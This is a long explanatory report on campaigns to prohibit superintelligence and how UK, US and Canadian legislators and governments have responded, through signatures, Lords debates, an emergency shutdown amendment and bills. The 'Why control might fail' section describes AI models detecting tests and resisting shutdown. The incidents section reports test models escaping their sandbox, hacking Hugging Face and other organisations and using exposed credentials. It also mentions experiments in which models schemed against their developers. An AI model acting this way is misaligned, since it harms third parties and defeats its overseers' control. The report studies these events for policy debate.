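# How parliaments and governments have responded to calls to prohibit superintelligence

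## What the campaigns ask for and how a legislature can respond

Superintelligence, short for artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies have said they intend to. Since late 2024, campaigners have asked legislators in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and elsewhere to ban attempts to build it. Some lawmakers have responded with signatures, debates, amendments and bills. None of the bills had become law by December 2026.

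Superintelligence would be a system that does nearly all intellectual work better than any person can, whereas computers have for decades beaten people at single tasks such as chess. Definitions differ on how much better the system must be, and at how much of the work. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the best-known public call for a prohibition, refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release on the Statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers only to "most cognitive tasks", which is a noticeably lower bar. The British and American bills each have their own definition.

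Company heads often describe something slightly short of this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with every tool that a person working at a computer has. Anthropic is one of the companies trying to build such a model. Amodei expects AI to be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if progress continues at its present exponential rate, though Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also quotes his caveat that this is "not certain".

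### Why control might fail

Engineers train a modern AI model on vast amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, then test it to find out what it does. This is uncomfortable but workable with today's models, because people can usually check the output and switch the system off. The worry is that both safeguards weaken as the system gets better. A model more capable than its overseers could detect when it is being tested, and they might be unable to tell good work from bad. It could also resist shutdown without any malice, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on.

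Speed makes this worse. If AI systems take over the work of designing AI systems, each generation might build a better one faster than people can examine it, which is called recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. Senior people in the industry now discuss this possibility. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made current AI possible. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, once described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line that *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour) quotes. Amodei has written more recently that serious risks from AI acting autonomously may not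 be far off.

The argument for prohibition rests on two unproven premises: that superintelligence is achievable and that methods of control will not keep up with it. In January 2026 the British government told the House of Lords that the definition of superintelligence, and whether anyone can achieve it, were matters of ongoing debate, according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). By November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was closer to the campaigners on the second premise. He told MPs that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, believes, without being certain, that capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee them, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

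Several incidents occurred between those two dates. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their closed test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's later review found that the models had also used publicly exposed credentials on other services, according to the legal news service Mondaq (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, adds that the AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) had reportedly been loose for a week before OpenAI realised. Anthropic then reviewed its own hacking tests and found that its models had reached the internet and compromised the infrastructure of three organisations, because a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the models with internet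 access. None of these models was superintelligent, and the Anthropic case is better evidence of human carelessness than of models escaping control, but politicians still cite these incidents. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, complained to Ahmed about how far she had to scroll to find the OpenAI attack in the news, and Mondaq places the British bill directly after these events.

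### Four demands that headlines merge

Binding regulation allows development to continue but places legal duties on AI developers that a regulator or court can enforce. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 is a modest example. It requires companies to be transparent about their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and sets up a mechanism for reporting critical incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

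A red line is narrower and stricter, forbidding one use, behaviour or capability outright. Examples would include a rule that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon and a rule against systems that copy themselves onto other people's computers.

A pause is a temporary halt that ends when stated conditions are in place. A prohibition is a legal ban on developing superintelligence. The American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 contains both, which may be why reports about it get muddled. Developers of advanced AI would have to stop work until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains. The ban on superintelligence has no such end point. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that only a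 further act of Congress could undo it.

The Statement on Superintelligence does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should stay in force until most scientists agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Those conditions make the prohibition resemble a pause, but the Statement sets no end date and names no body to judge whether they have been met, so it could last indefinitely. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed, told Hardin that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, whereas the institute's own newsletter had "Ban" in its title.

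ControlAI, the other main campaign group, asks British parliamentarians to sign a statement that describes superintelligence as a security threat but requests only binding regulation. Its *Campaign Statement* for Canada goes further and urges the country to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. British and Canadian signatories have therefore endorsed different policies, which matters when counting support.

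### The campaigners

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023. It ran three campaigns up to mid-2024, one of them against deepfakes, and since the end of 2024 it has worked only on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. ControlAI's *About Us* describes it as a private company limited by guarantee in the UK and a 501(c)(4) in the US, a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely.

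The group wants an international prohibition, which it believes only the executive branches of powerful countries can negotiate. Miotti and colleagues think executives rarely take bold positions unprompted and mostly follow the pressures around them, so the group tries to create pressure from many sides at once. Staff brief lawmakers one at a time, ask each for a public signature at the end of the meeting, and later press for speeches and bills. The group keeps a count for each step. It had fewer than 15 staff in 2025 and says it has held more than 300 meetings with lawmakers.

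Miotti and colleagues want $50 million a year. They put the chance of winning an international ban at about 10% on that budget and about 30% on $500 million, and they admit that both estimates come mostly from gut feeling. The estimates also appear in an appeal to donors, so they should be read with caution. Less information is available about current funding. ControlAI's entry in the lobby register of the German Bundestag (2026) shows donations between €110,001 and €120,000 for February to December 2025, from a single named donor, Secure Future Research. The entry probably covers only the American arm, because it gives a Washington address and that sum would not pay a team of this size for long.

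The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is older and larger, with more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe. It also works on a wider range of dangers from powerful technology. It released the Statement on 22 October 2025, with signatories including AI scientists, retired security officials and Prince Harry. Almost 65,000 people had signed within the month. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

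FLI published an American opinion poll at the same time. 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73% supported robust regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Hardin that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure seems to count everyone except the 5% who backed unregulated development, a much broader group than those who would support a prohibition. The 64% figure is the better guide to support for a prohibition, though polls commissioned by a campaign call for caution.

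### From a signature to a treaty

Uptake, meaning any formal response to a campaign by a legislator or government, comes in degrees. A signature is the cheapest. It puts a name on record and changes no law. Westminster even has an official version, the early day motion, which MPs sign and the House hardly ever debates. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, treats those motions as a low commitment but rates ControlAI's statement as a high one. That looks generous. The analysis itself gives public backing for specific legislation as its example of a high commitment, and the British statement names no bill. (It is also the work of members of a community that collaborates with ControlAI, as they openly say.)

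A parliamentary question takes a little more effort and obliges a minister to state a position. A debate does the same at greater length and with more speakers, and usually ends without a binding vote. Committee hearings, which ControlAI helped bring about in Canada, serve a similar purpose and put witnesses' testimony on the record.

A legislator can propose law by tabling an amendment to a bill already in progress, which avoids the need to find parliamentary time for a new one. In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill. It would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Government opposition does not automatically defeat an amendment, as Mondaq points out in discussing similar proposals from the Lords, but it makes success much less likely.

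A backbench bill is a complete draft law introduced by a legislator who is not a minister. Campaigners can make this easier by supplying the text, as ControlAI did for the British bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for the UK records that the group took a draft to 10 Downing Street as well as offering it to MPs. A government bill, by contrast, comes with ministers' authority, civil service drafting and, in a parliamentary system, normally a majority. A treaty goes further because it binds a state towards other states. The executive negotiates treaties in all three countries, and in the US the Senate must then approve them by a two-thirds vote.

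British lawmakers have moved from signing a motion to passing a law before. lgonza describes the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign that began in May 2005 and persuaded 412 MPs, 64% of the total, to sign an early day motion. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act followed in November 2008. However, the campaign had a coalition of over 100 organisations, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem.

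### Who controls the timetable

In the House of Commons, government business takes precedence unless the rules provide otherwise. The rules set aside thirteen Fridays in a session for backbench bills, known as private members' bills, and a ballot gives twenty MPs first claim on that time. An MP can also use the Ten Minute Rule to make a short speech and obtain leave to introduce a bill. This is good publicity, but the bill still needs a second reading, the first debate and vote on its principle. If time runs out on a Friday before the bill is reached, a single MP can block it by shouting "object". A bill that would cost public money also needs a resolution that only a minister can move. Without government help, a backbench bill therefore almost always lapses at the end of the session.

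In the United States, the president does not sit in Congress or control its timetable. Any member can introduce a bill on any working day, and members introduce thousands. Committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. The majority party's leaders then control what reaches the House floor. In the Senate, the majority leader sets the agenda, and most bills need 60 of 100 votes to close debate. The president can veto any bill that passes both chambers. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, which is why Sanders plans to revive his in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms. That would give the sponsors' side control of the committees and the floor agenda, but the president could still veto their bills.

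Canada's Parliament works much like Britain's. The government's House leader schedules most of the House's week, backbenchers share about an hour a day for their own bills and motions, and a draw decides the order in which they take turns. A bill that spends public money needs a royal recommendation, which only a minister can obtain.

In London and Ottawa, the people who most need persuading are ministers, but ControlAI has put most of its effort elsewhere. In the UK, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with roughly one with ControlAI. The comparison is a little unfair because ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers, but it does show that the industry thinks ministers make the decisions.

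Introducing a bill can still be worthwhile. The sponsor of the British bill concedes in PoliticsHome that it may not deliver an international agreement on its own, but argues that it will make the government confront the threat. The bill did at least get a quick response.

### Timeline, 2024 to 2026

- November–December 2024: ControlAI begins briefing UK parliamentarians one by one. (ControlAI dates the start to November, lgonza to December.)
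- 22 October 2025: FLI releases the Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports the same day.
- 19 January 2026: ControlAI enters the German parliament's lobby register.
- 26 January 2026: The House of Lords takes an oral question on superintelligent AI.
- 18 March 2026: MPs table the amendment on emergency shutdown of data centres and AI systems.
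- 5 May 2026: ControlAI reports 125 UK signatories, 32 of them from the devolved legislatures.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic begins reviewing its own tests.
- By 30 July 2026: The new British prime minister has appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet.
- September 2026: Alex Sobel, a backbench MP, introduces a bill to prohibit superintelligence in the UK.
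- 15 September 2026: More than 70 MPs and peers have asked Burnham to back Sobel's bill, and the government calls a ban the wrong approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.
- 23 September 2026: Sanders introduces the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Senate.
- 24 September 2026: Casar introduces the companion bill in the House of Representatives.
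- November 2026: After the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari urges Democrats to put a pause, regulation and a superintelligence ban at the top of their agenda.
- 30 November 2026: Burnham tells MPs that AI is at a "tipping point" and that Britain will seek a "Manchester compact" on AI at the G20 summit of November 2027.
- December 2026: Neither American bill has become law, with the new Congress due in January.

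## The UK parliamentarians' statement on superintelligence

ControlAI's four-sentence British statement calls for binding regulation, and more than 125 lawmakers have signed it. Alex Sobel cited that number in PoliticsHome when he argued for his bill to prohibit superintelligence. He described the statement accurately, but readers could easily mistake the signatures for support for a ban.

### What the signatories agreed to

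The statement, which ControlAI publishes with its list of supporters, begins with the fact that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published that line in May 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. An MP can accept that they gave this warning without sharing their view. Descriptions of the campaign tend to miss this distinction. lgonza, for example, calls the text "a statement recognising AI extinction risk", although strictly the signatories recognise only that experts have warned of it.

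The next sentence praises specialised AI, such as systems that advance science and medicine, for its benefits to growth, innovation and public services. A lawmaker who wants more AI in hospitals can therefore sign without looking like an opponent of technology. But the statement's two categories, specialised AI and superintelligence, leave out general-purpose models like ChatGPT, which are the systems that companies are trying to develop into superintelligence.

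The signatories then make their strongest claim, which is also the only one about danger that they make in their own voice: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." Most official sources use "could" rather than "would". According to the House of Lords Library, experts agree that current systems cannot undermine human control, though some systems have begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities they would need. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that some of those abilities were improving. Someone could accept these findings and still think "would" is too confident about a technology that does not exist.

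The statement does not define "superintelligent". ControlAI's home page defines superintelligent AI as "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". If the term means that, the claim that superintelligent AI threatens national security is close to true by definition, since anything more powerful than every nation would be such a threat. If it means AI that does intellectual work better than people, the claim needs an argument about why control would fail.

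The signatories end by saying that Britain can get the benefits of AI and reduce the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". They don't say what the regulation should contain. It could be a licensing scheme, compulsory safety tests or a duty to report accidents, and a government could introduce any of these while companies carried on towards superintelligence. Regulation seems a mild response if, as the statement's previous sentence says, superintelligent systems would compromise global security.

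ControlAI's own aim goes well beyond this request. In September 2026 Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argued that merely slowing development down would do nothing about the extinction threat. He had taken the same line in December 2025, when California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* quoted his call for a prohibition alongside the much milder text that the lawmakers had signed. The group's German statement asks for a prohibition, as the Canadian one does. (It seems to have been adapted in a hurry, because ControlAI left in the sentence about what Canada should negotiate.)

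Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that staff turned the conversation towards prohibition once parliamentarians understood the issue better. This is a normal way to campaign, and ControlAI is open about its aims, but signing the statement did not mean agreeing to prohibition.

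### The promise of an AI bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". ControlAI reused the key words almost unchanged in its statement, so a Labour backbencher who signs it is asking ministers to keep an election promise. That is easier to defend to party managers than a new demand.

Ministers began to weaken the promise within weeks of the election. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's legislative plans, they said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. That autumn Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would follow in 2025. By the summer of 2025 ministers had delayed it again, in favour of a broader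 bill that would also cover copyright.

That bill has not appeared either. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, from September 2026, found no movement under Andy Burnham. The last significant legislation to touch on AI was the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The two Houses argued at length over AI and copyright in that bill, but it was not an AI regulation bill. Peers have complained about the missing legislation, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a new AI bill. Burnham's proposed G20 compact is not the domestic law that the signatories requested.

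The statement's one request has gone unmet for two years, even though the governing party had already promised it. This is a bad sign for a more demanding request, although the broken promise on regulation may have pushed some signatories to support stronger measures.

### How ControlAI collected the signatures

The group had no contacts in Parliament when it started. According to García Martínez, it first asked for support in September 2024, two months before systematic briefing began.

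In an earlier piece, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez explains that she first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to those who had shown none, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. When they didn't answer, she kept writing, because she thought success depended on being at the top of an inbox at the right moment.

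A briefing lasted about 45 minutes, usually with two ControlAI staff. García Martínez handed lawmakers the 2023 statement and let them read the signatories' names. She had found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" did not work well, because lawmakers had no reason to believe a stranger from a campaign group. She then explained how engineers train AI models, and described experiments in which models had schemed against their developers' intentions. To make the case for regulation, she compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must all meet safety standards before the public uses them. She also brought press cuttings and a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She waited until after this to ask for a signature and for the name of a colleague who might be interested.

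Some lawmakers objected. A few suspected AI executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. She answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that employees had given up valuable shares to do the same. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop a dangerous project.

García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. No one in their offices had time to research it. For many of them, ControlAI's briefing was probably their longest conversation about AI risk, and it presented only one side. But several said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

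Constituents also applied pressure. ControlAI offers the public an online tool for writing to their representatives, and lgonza reports that UK subscribers to its mailing list had sent more than 10,000 emails. ControlAI invites people to use the tool to call for legislation prohibiting superintelligence, but the parliamentarians' statement asks for regulation, so an MP could sign it after receiving a constituent's letter demanding a ban.

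By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers who had met ControlAI had signed. A year later, lgonza put the rate at 48.5%, excluding anyone who already supported the campaign before the meeting. lgonza mentions more than 160 meetings, and 48.5% of 160 is about 78. That would leave roughly 45 of the 125 signatures from people who did not need a briefing to persuade them. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to constituents' emails alone. The other signatories in this group presumably followed a colleague's example or already agreed.

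This fits García Martínez's description of how the campaign grew. The first few signatures were the hardest to get, because nobody wanted to go first. The campaign then grew steadily from about ten supporters to 40 or 50, through one briefing after another. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to sign a statement that people they trusted had already signed.

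### Who has signed

The total passed 100 in December 2025 and reached 125 by 5 May 2026. lgonza counts 93 of those at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI's published list from the same month is slightly shorter, with 120 different names: 44 MPs, 44 peers, 16 members of the Scottish Parliament, nine of the Welsh Senedd and seven of the Northern Ireland Assembly. (One MP, Kim Johnson, appears twice.)

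The statement has been gaining signatures more slowly, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The first hundred signatures took about 13 months from the start of systematic briefing, or nearly eight a month. The next 25 took five months, or five a month. Ahmed still gave the total as more than 125 at the end of July, and ControlAI's home page had "over 125" in August, so the count had barely moved during the summer when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The group may have shifted its effort to the Sobel bill, and parliamentary debate can grow even when the list of signatories does not.

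ControlAI's support is cross-party, as it says, but the parties are very unevenly represented. The table groups the 44 MPs on its list by the party they were elected for in July 2024.

| Party | MPs elected in July 2024 | MPs on ControlAI's list, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
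| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| Social Democratic and Labour Party | 2 | 1 |
| Alliance | 1 | 1 |

More than half of the signatories are from Labour, but only about 6% of Labour MPs have signed. All four Plaid Cymru MPs and all four Greens elected in 2024 have signed, compared with four of the 193 MPs from the two largest opposition parties, the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats. Several of the Labour signatories, such as John McDonnell, Nadia Whittome and Brian Leishman, are on the left of the party and have often disagreed with its leadership, so the government can tolerate their disapproval.

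In the Lords, by contrast, Conservatives are the largest group, with around 17 of the 44 peers. The rest include Labour and Liberal Democrat peers, independent crossbenchers and two bishops. Many have held office, among them the former AI minister Viscount Camrose and the former defence secretary Lord Browne. Peers have no constituents to answer to, but the Lords can only delay most bills.

Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May 2026, two days after lgonza's count, so some of the 25 members of devolved legislatures have probably lost or given up their seats. These legislatures have no power to set AI policy for the whole UK.

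### Did the campaign cause this?

The most detailed assessment is lgonza's, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited resources. It is not independent, because lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded. Torchbearer Community says it has sent 140,000 messages to lawmakers jointly with ControlAI, which makes it a participant in the campaign. The two writers also took their data from ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, its website and its staff, and let ControlAI comment on the draft. No separate reply from ControlAI appears beneath the post.

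A comparison of ControlAI's campaign with eight others, mostly on climate and foreign policy, found that all eight had some advantage at the start that ControlAI lacked, such as founders with parliamentary connections or an issue the public already cared about. ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year with roughly three staff working on Parliament, or about 31 per staff member. The People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in a year. Boris Johnson signed it within ten days of its launch. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, averaged about 45 MPs and peers a year.

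ControlAI's record is good for such a small group, but the comparison with the People's Pledge overstates it. The People's Pledge total contains only MPs, whereas ControlAI's includes peers and devolved members. ControlAI gained about 35 MPs a year, well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. The claim about efficiency is also doubtful. lgonza estimates that Zero Hour had one or two staff working on Parliament, which gives between 22 and 45 signatories per person per year, and ControlAI's 31 falls in the middle of that range. lgonza's figure of 8.9% for the share of parliamentarians who signed also seems too high. With 650 MPs, well over 700 peers and 279 devolved members, 125 signatures come to about 7%.

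lgonza concludes that ControlAI was clearly the major contributor to parliamentarians speaking out about extinction risk, because this had happened on such a scale only in the UK. The timing supports that to a degree. Before the campaign, lgonza found just one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on the risk. And it is hard to see how these particular four sentences would have gathered names without someone asking for them.

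It is much less clear how many signatories changed their minds. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron had worked on AI policy for years before ControlAI approached anyone in Parliament. PauseAI UK, another campaign group, was active over the same period and also worked on amendments to the cyber security bill. García Martínez herself cites the visible speed of AI progress and sexualised deepfakes, which made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate. Lawmakers who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI risk are also probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email, so ControlAI should not expect half of the remaining MPs to sign if it met them.

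lgonza acknowledges part of this and lists five limits: the data cannot separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people using it; signatures are not policy; some parliamentarians might have reached the same view anyway; the search for earlier coalitions was not exhaustive; and speed of recruitment is only one aspect of success and leaves out how deep the support is and whether it survives an election.

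Despite those limits, they recommend giving ControlAI more money, as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. The assessment doesn't support that ranking, because it gives staff numbers but not the campaign's cost, and it doesn't compare the campaign with other work on AI safety. A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, a LessWrong post, objects that the jury is "still very much out" on whether calling for a moratorium works better than building support for the AI Security Institute and better testing.

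### How much a signature tells us

García Martínez gives a good reason for taking signatures seriously. Nearly all parliamentarians will politely say that a meeting was useful, so she looks for actions they could have declined to take. Staff and MPs who saw an early draft told her that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", but more than a hundred people did. Their signatures are evidence that a lawmaker can discuss the subject in public without ridicule, which was far from obvious in 2024.

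A signature is much weaker evidence of policy views, because people with quite different aims can agree to the text. Luciana Berger, who signed, told Ahmed that she would count serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails as success. She complained that Britain was being left behind in AI development. Lord Browne warns on ControlAI's home page that superintelligence could be catastrophic and that "control must come first", which is compatible with building it once it can be controlled.

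Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer and former environment minister, went further when the campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, urging Britain to push for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence until people know how to contain it. Sobel, another signatory, wants a prohibition in British law.

Fewer parliamentarians have backed the stronger commitments. The statement has 125 signatures, while lgonza credits the briefings with 20 public statements about extinction risk, and 11 MPs co-sponsored the shutdown amendment. Stan reported that more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter in September 2026 asking Burnham to back Sobel's ban. Devolved members had no part in the letter, so its total is best compared with the statement's 93 Westminster signatories. If everyone who signed the letter had also signed the statement, about three-quarters of those 93 had moved from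 supporting regulation to supporting prohibition. The true proportion is probably lower, because some of the letter's supporters may never have signed the statement. Even so, 70 is a surprisingly large number for a demand that the government had rejected, and it is a better guide than 125 to how many British parliamentarians want a ban.

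## UK debates, questions and the data centre shutdown amendment, January to summer 2026

Peers raised superintelligence four times in less than four weeks at the start of 2026. Ministers, who have to reply to questions in Parliament, responded each time without accepting or rejecting a prohibition. In March a group of MPs proposed a much milder measure, a power to shut down data centres in an emergency. The Commons never voted on it, and the government rejected the same idea in September.

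### Four exchanges in the House of Lords

| Date | Who asked | What they asked | Who replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Lord Fairfax of Cameron (Conservative), short debate | What is the government doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable? | Lord Leong |
| 26 January | Lord Hunt of Kings Heath (Labour), oral question | Will it talk to other countries about safety controls on superintelligence? | Baroness Lloyd of Effra |
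| 29 January | Lord Hunt, short debate | What plans does it have to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI? | Baroness Lloyd |
| 3 February | Baroness Berger (Labour), oral question | When will superintelligence arrive, and how will it affect the UK? | Lord Leong |

An oral question lasts about ten minutes and a short debate about an hour, and peers did not have to vote in either. ControlAI helped with several of the speeches. Fairfax, Hunt and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, thanked it for its support. Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, credited its briefings for her understanding that no technical solution is in sight.

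### Lord Fairfax's three requests

Fairfax based his question on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". According to the official record, republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2026), he then urged the government to publicly recognise that superintelligence poses an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it on British soil, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He thought there might be only five years to act. Baroness Cass, an independent crossbencher, agreed with nearly all of this but feared that five years was optimistic.

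Eleven other peers spoke before the minister, and most of them had different priorities. Only Lord Goldsmith called for a prohibition in his own words, and he wanted it to last until people know how to control superintelligence. Baroness Kidron was more worried that Britain was becoming dependent on American technology companies. Baroness Bennett, a Green, thought there was a lot of hype about human-level AI. Several speakers wanted the binding regulation Labour had promised in its manifesto.

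Leong replied at length but did not directly address any of the three requests. On the danger, he said that the MI5 warning was about responsibility, not panic or science fiction, and he did not use the word "extinction". He said that some experts believed artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most tasks, could arrive by 2030, but that the government could not be sure how the technology would develop. This uncertainty doesn't explain why he did not say whether the government would let a company build superintelligence in Britain, since it could decide that without knowing when superintelligence will arrive.

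On development in the UK, Leong described tests and research. The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, and companies had used its findings to strengthen their safeguards. The government was also backing the institute's alignment project, which will distribute up to £15 million for research into keeping advanced systems controllable. He mentioned about £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to help British AI companies in the same speech. (The comparison is a little harsh, since the £15 million does not include the institute's own budget.)

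The government responded to Fairfax's request for an international prohibition by saying that Britain was discussing AI at the G7, the OECD and the United Nations, and that its institute was leading an international network on how to measure and evaluate advanced AI. That work would help anyone enforcing a prohibition judge when a system was too capable, but sharing test methods does not commit a country to stopping anything.

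Leong did not answer any of the three requests during the debate. The closest he came to taking a position was saying in his closing summary that "Safety is not about stopping progress." He promised to write to peers whose questions he had not answered, so Fairfax may have received a fuller response by letter.

### Lord Hunt's moratorium

Hunt had been a minister under Tony Blair, Gordon Brown and Keir Starmer, which made him a more awkward critic for a Labour government than a Conservative hereditary peer would have been. On 26 January he told Baroness Lloyd that the companies developing superintelligence did not know what the outcome would be and that they currently faced no barriers. She agreed that collaboration with other countries was critical. When Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, asked whether Britain was making full use of its ability to bring countries together on AI safety,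 she cited the number of recent trade deals among her evidence of good relationships, according to Hansard.

Baroness Harding suggested an ethics commission modelled on the Warnock committee, which considered embryo research in the 1980s. She worried that the AI Security Institute studied what AI does but not what it should do. Lloyd replied by praising the institute's research, which didn't really address her concern.

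Three days later Hunt opened a full debate on an international moratorium. He argued that countries had reached agreements in times at least as turbulent as the present, citing the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s. He also noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had just said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries also paused.

About half of the ten peers who spoke before the minister supported some kind of moratorium or prohibition. The Bishop of Hereford called an international moratorium "the only safe way forward" until machines could have virtues such as wisdom and love, and protections to shut them down safely, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Hereford speaks in debate on establishing moratorium on super-intelligent AI* (2026). Foster repeated Fairfax's requests that the government formally acknowledge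 the extinction risk as a national security priority and lead international efforts to prohibit superintelligence.

The opponents mostly accepted the danger but doubted that a moratorium would work. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He wanted ministers to consult on regulating general-purpose AI and to consider forcing companies to open their models to safety tests, which they currently do only voluntarily. Lord Patel, another crossbencher, also said moratoriums would not work, and he didn't want to delay research on proteins and disease. A third speaker thought a moratorium highly desirable but saw no chance of one while Donald Trump was president.

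In Westminster Brief's transcript, the last peer to speak before the minister made the most detailed case against a moratorium. He said North Korea had managed to build a nuclear weapon even though doing so takes enormous facilities that other countries can observe. Superintelligence, he argued, would need far fewer resources and be much easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would restrain the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on.

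That would be a strong argument against Britain or the West stopping alone, but Hunt had asked for an international agreement. The claim about hiding is also doubtful, because a terrorist group could not easily obtain or conceal the equipment. Goldsmith had pointed out on 8 January that the most advanced AI depends on chips that are made with scarce machines and installed in massive data centres. The argument would be stronger if developers could build such systems with much less computing power.

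Supporters exaggerated too. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, said every country had signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer within two years, although universal ratification took until 2009. He also said more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign, then listed a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence among its proposals. Goldsmith had told the earlier debate that many parliamentarians, including many in the room, had called for a prohibition. Those parliamentarians had signed only a call for regulation. Ministers knew this, so these claims of support were unlikely to add much pressure.

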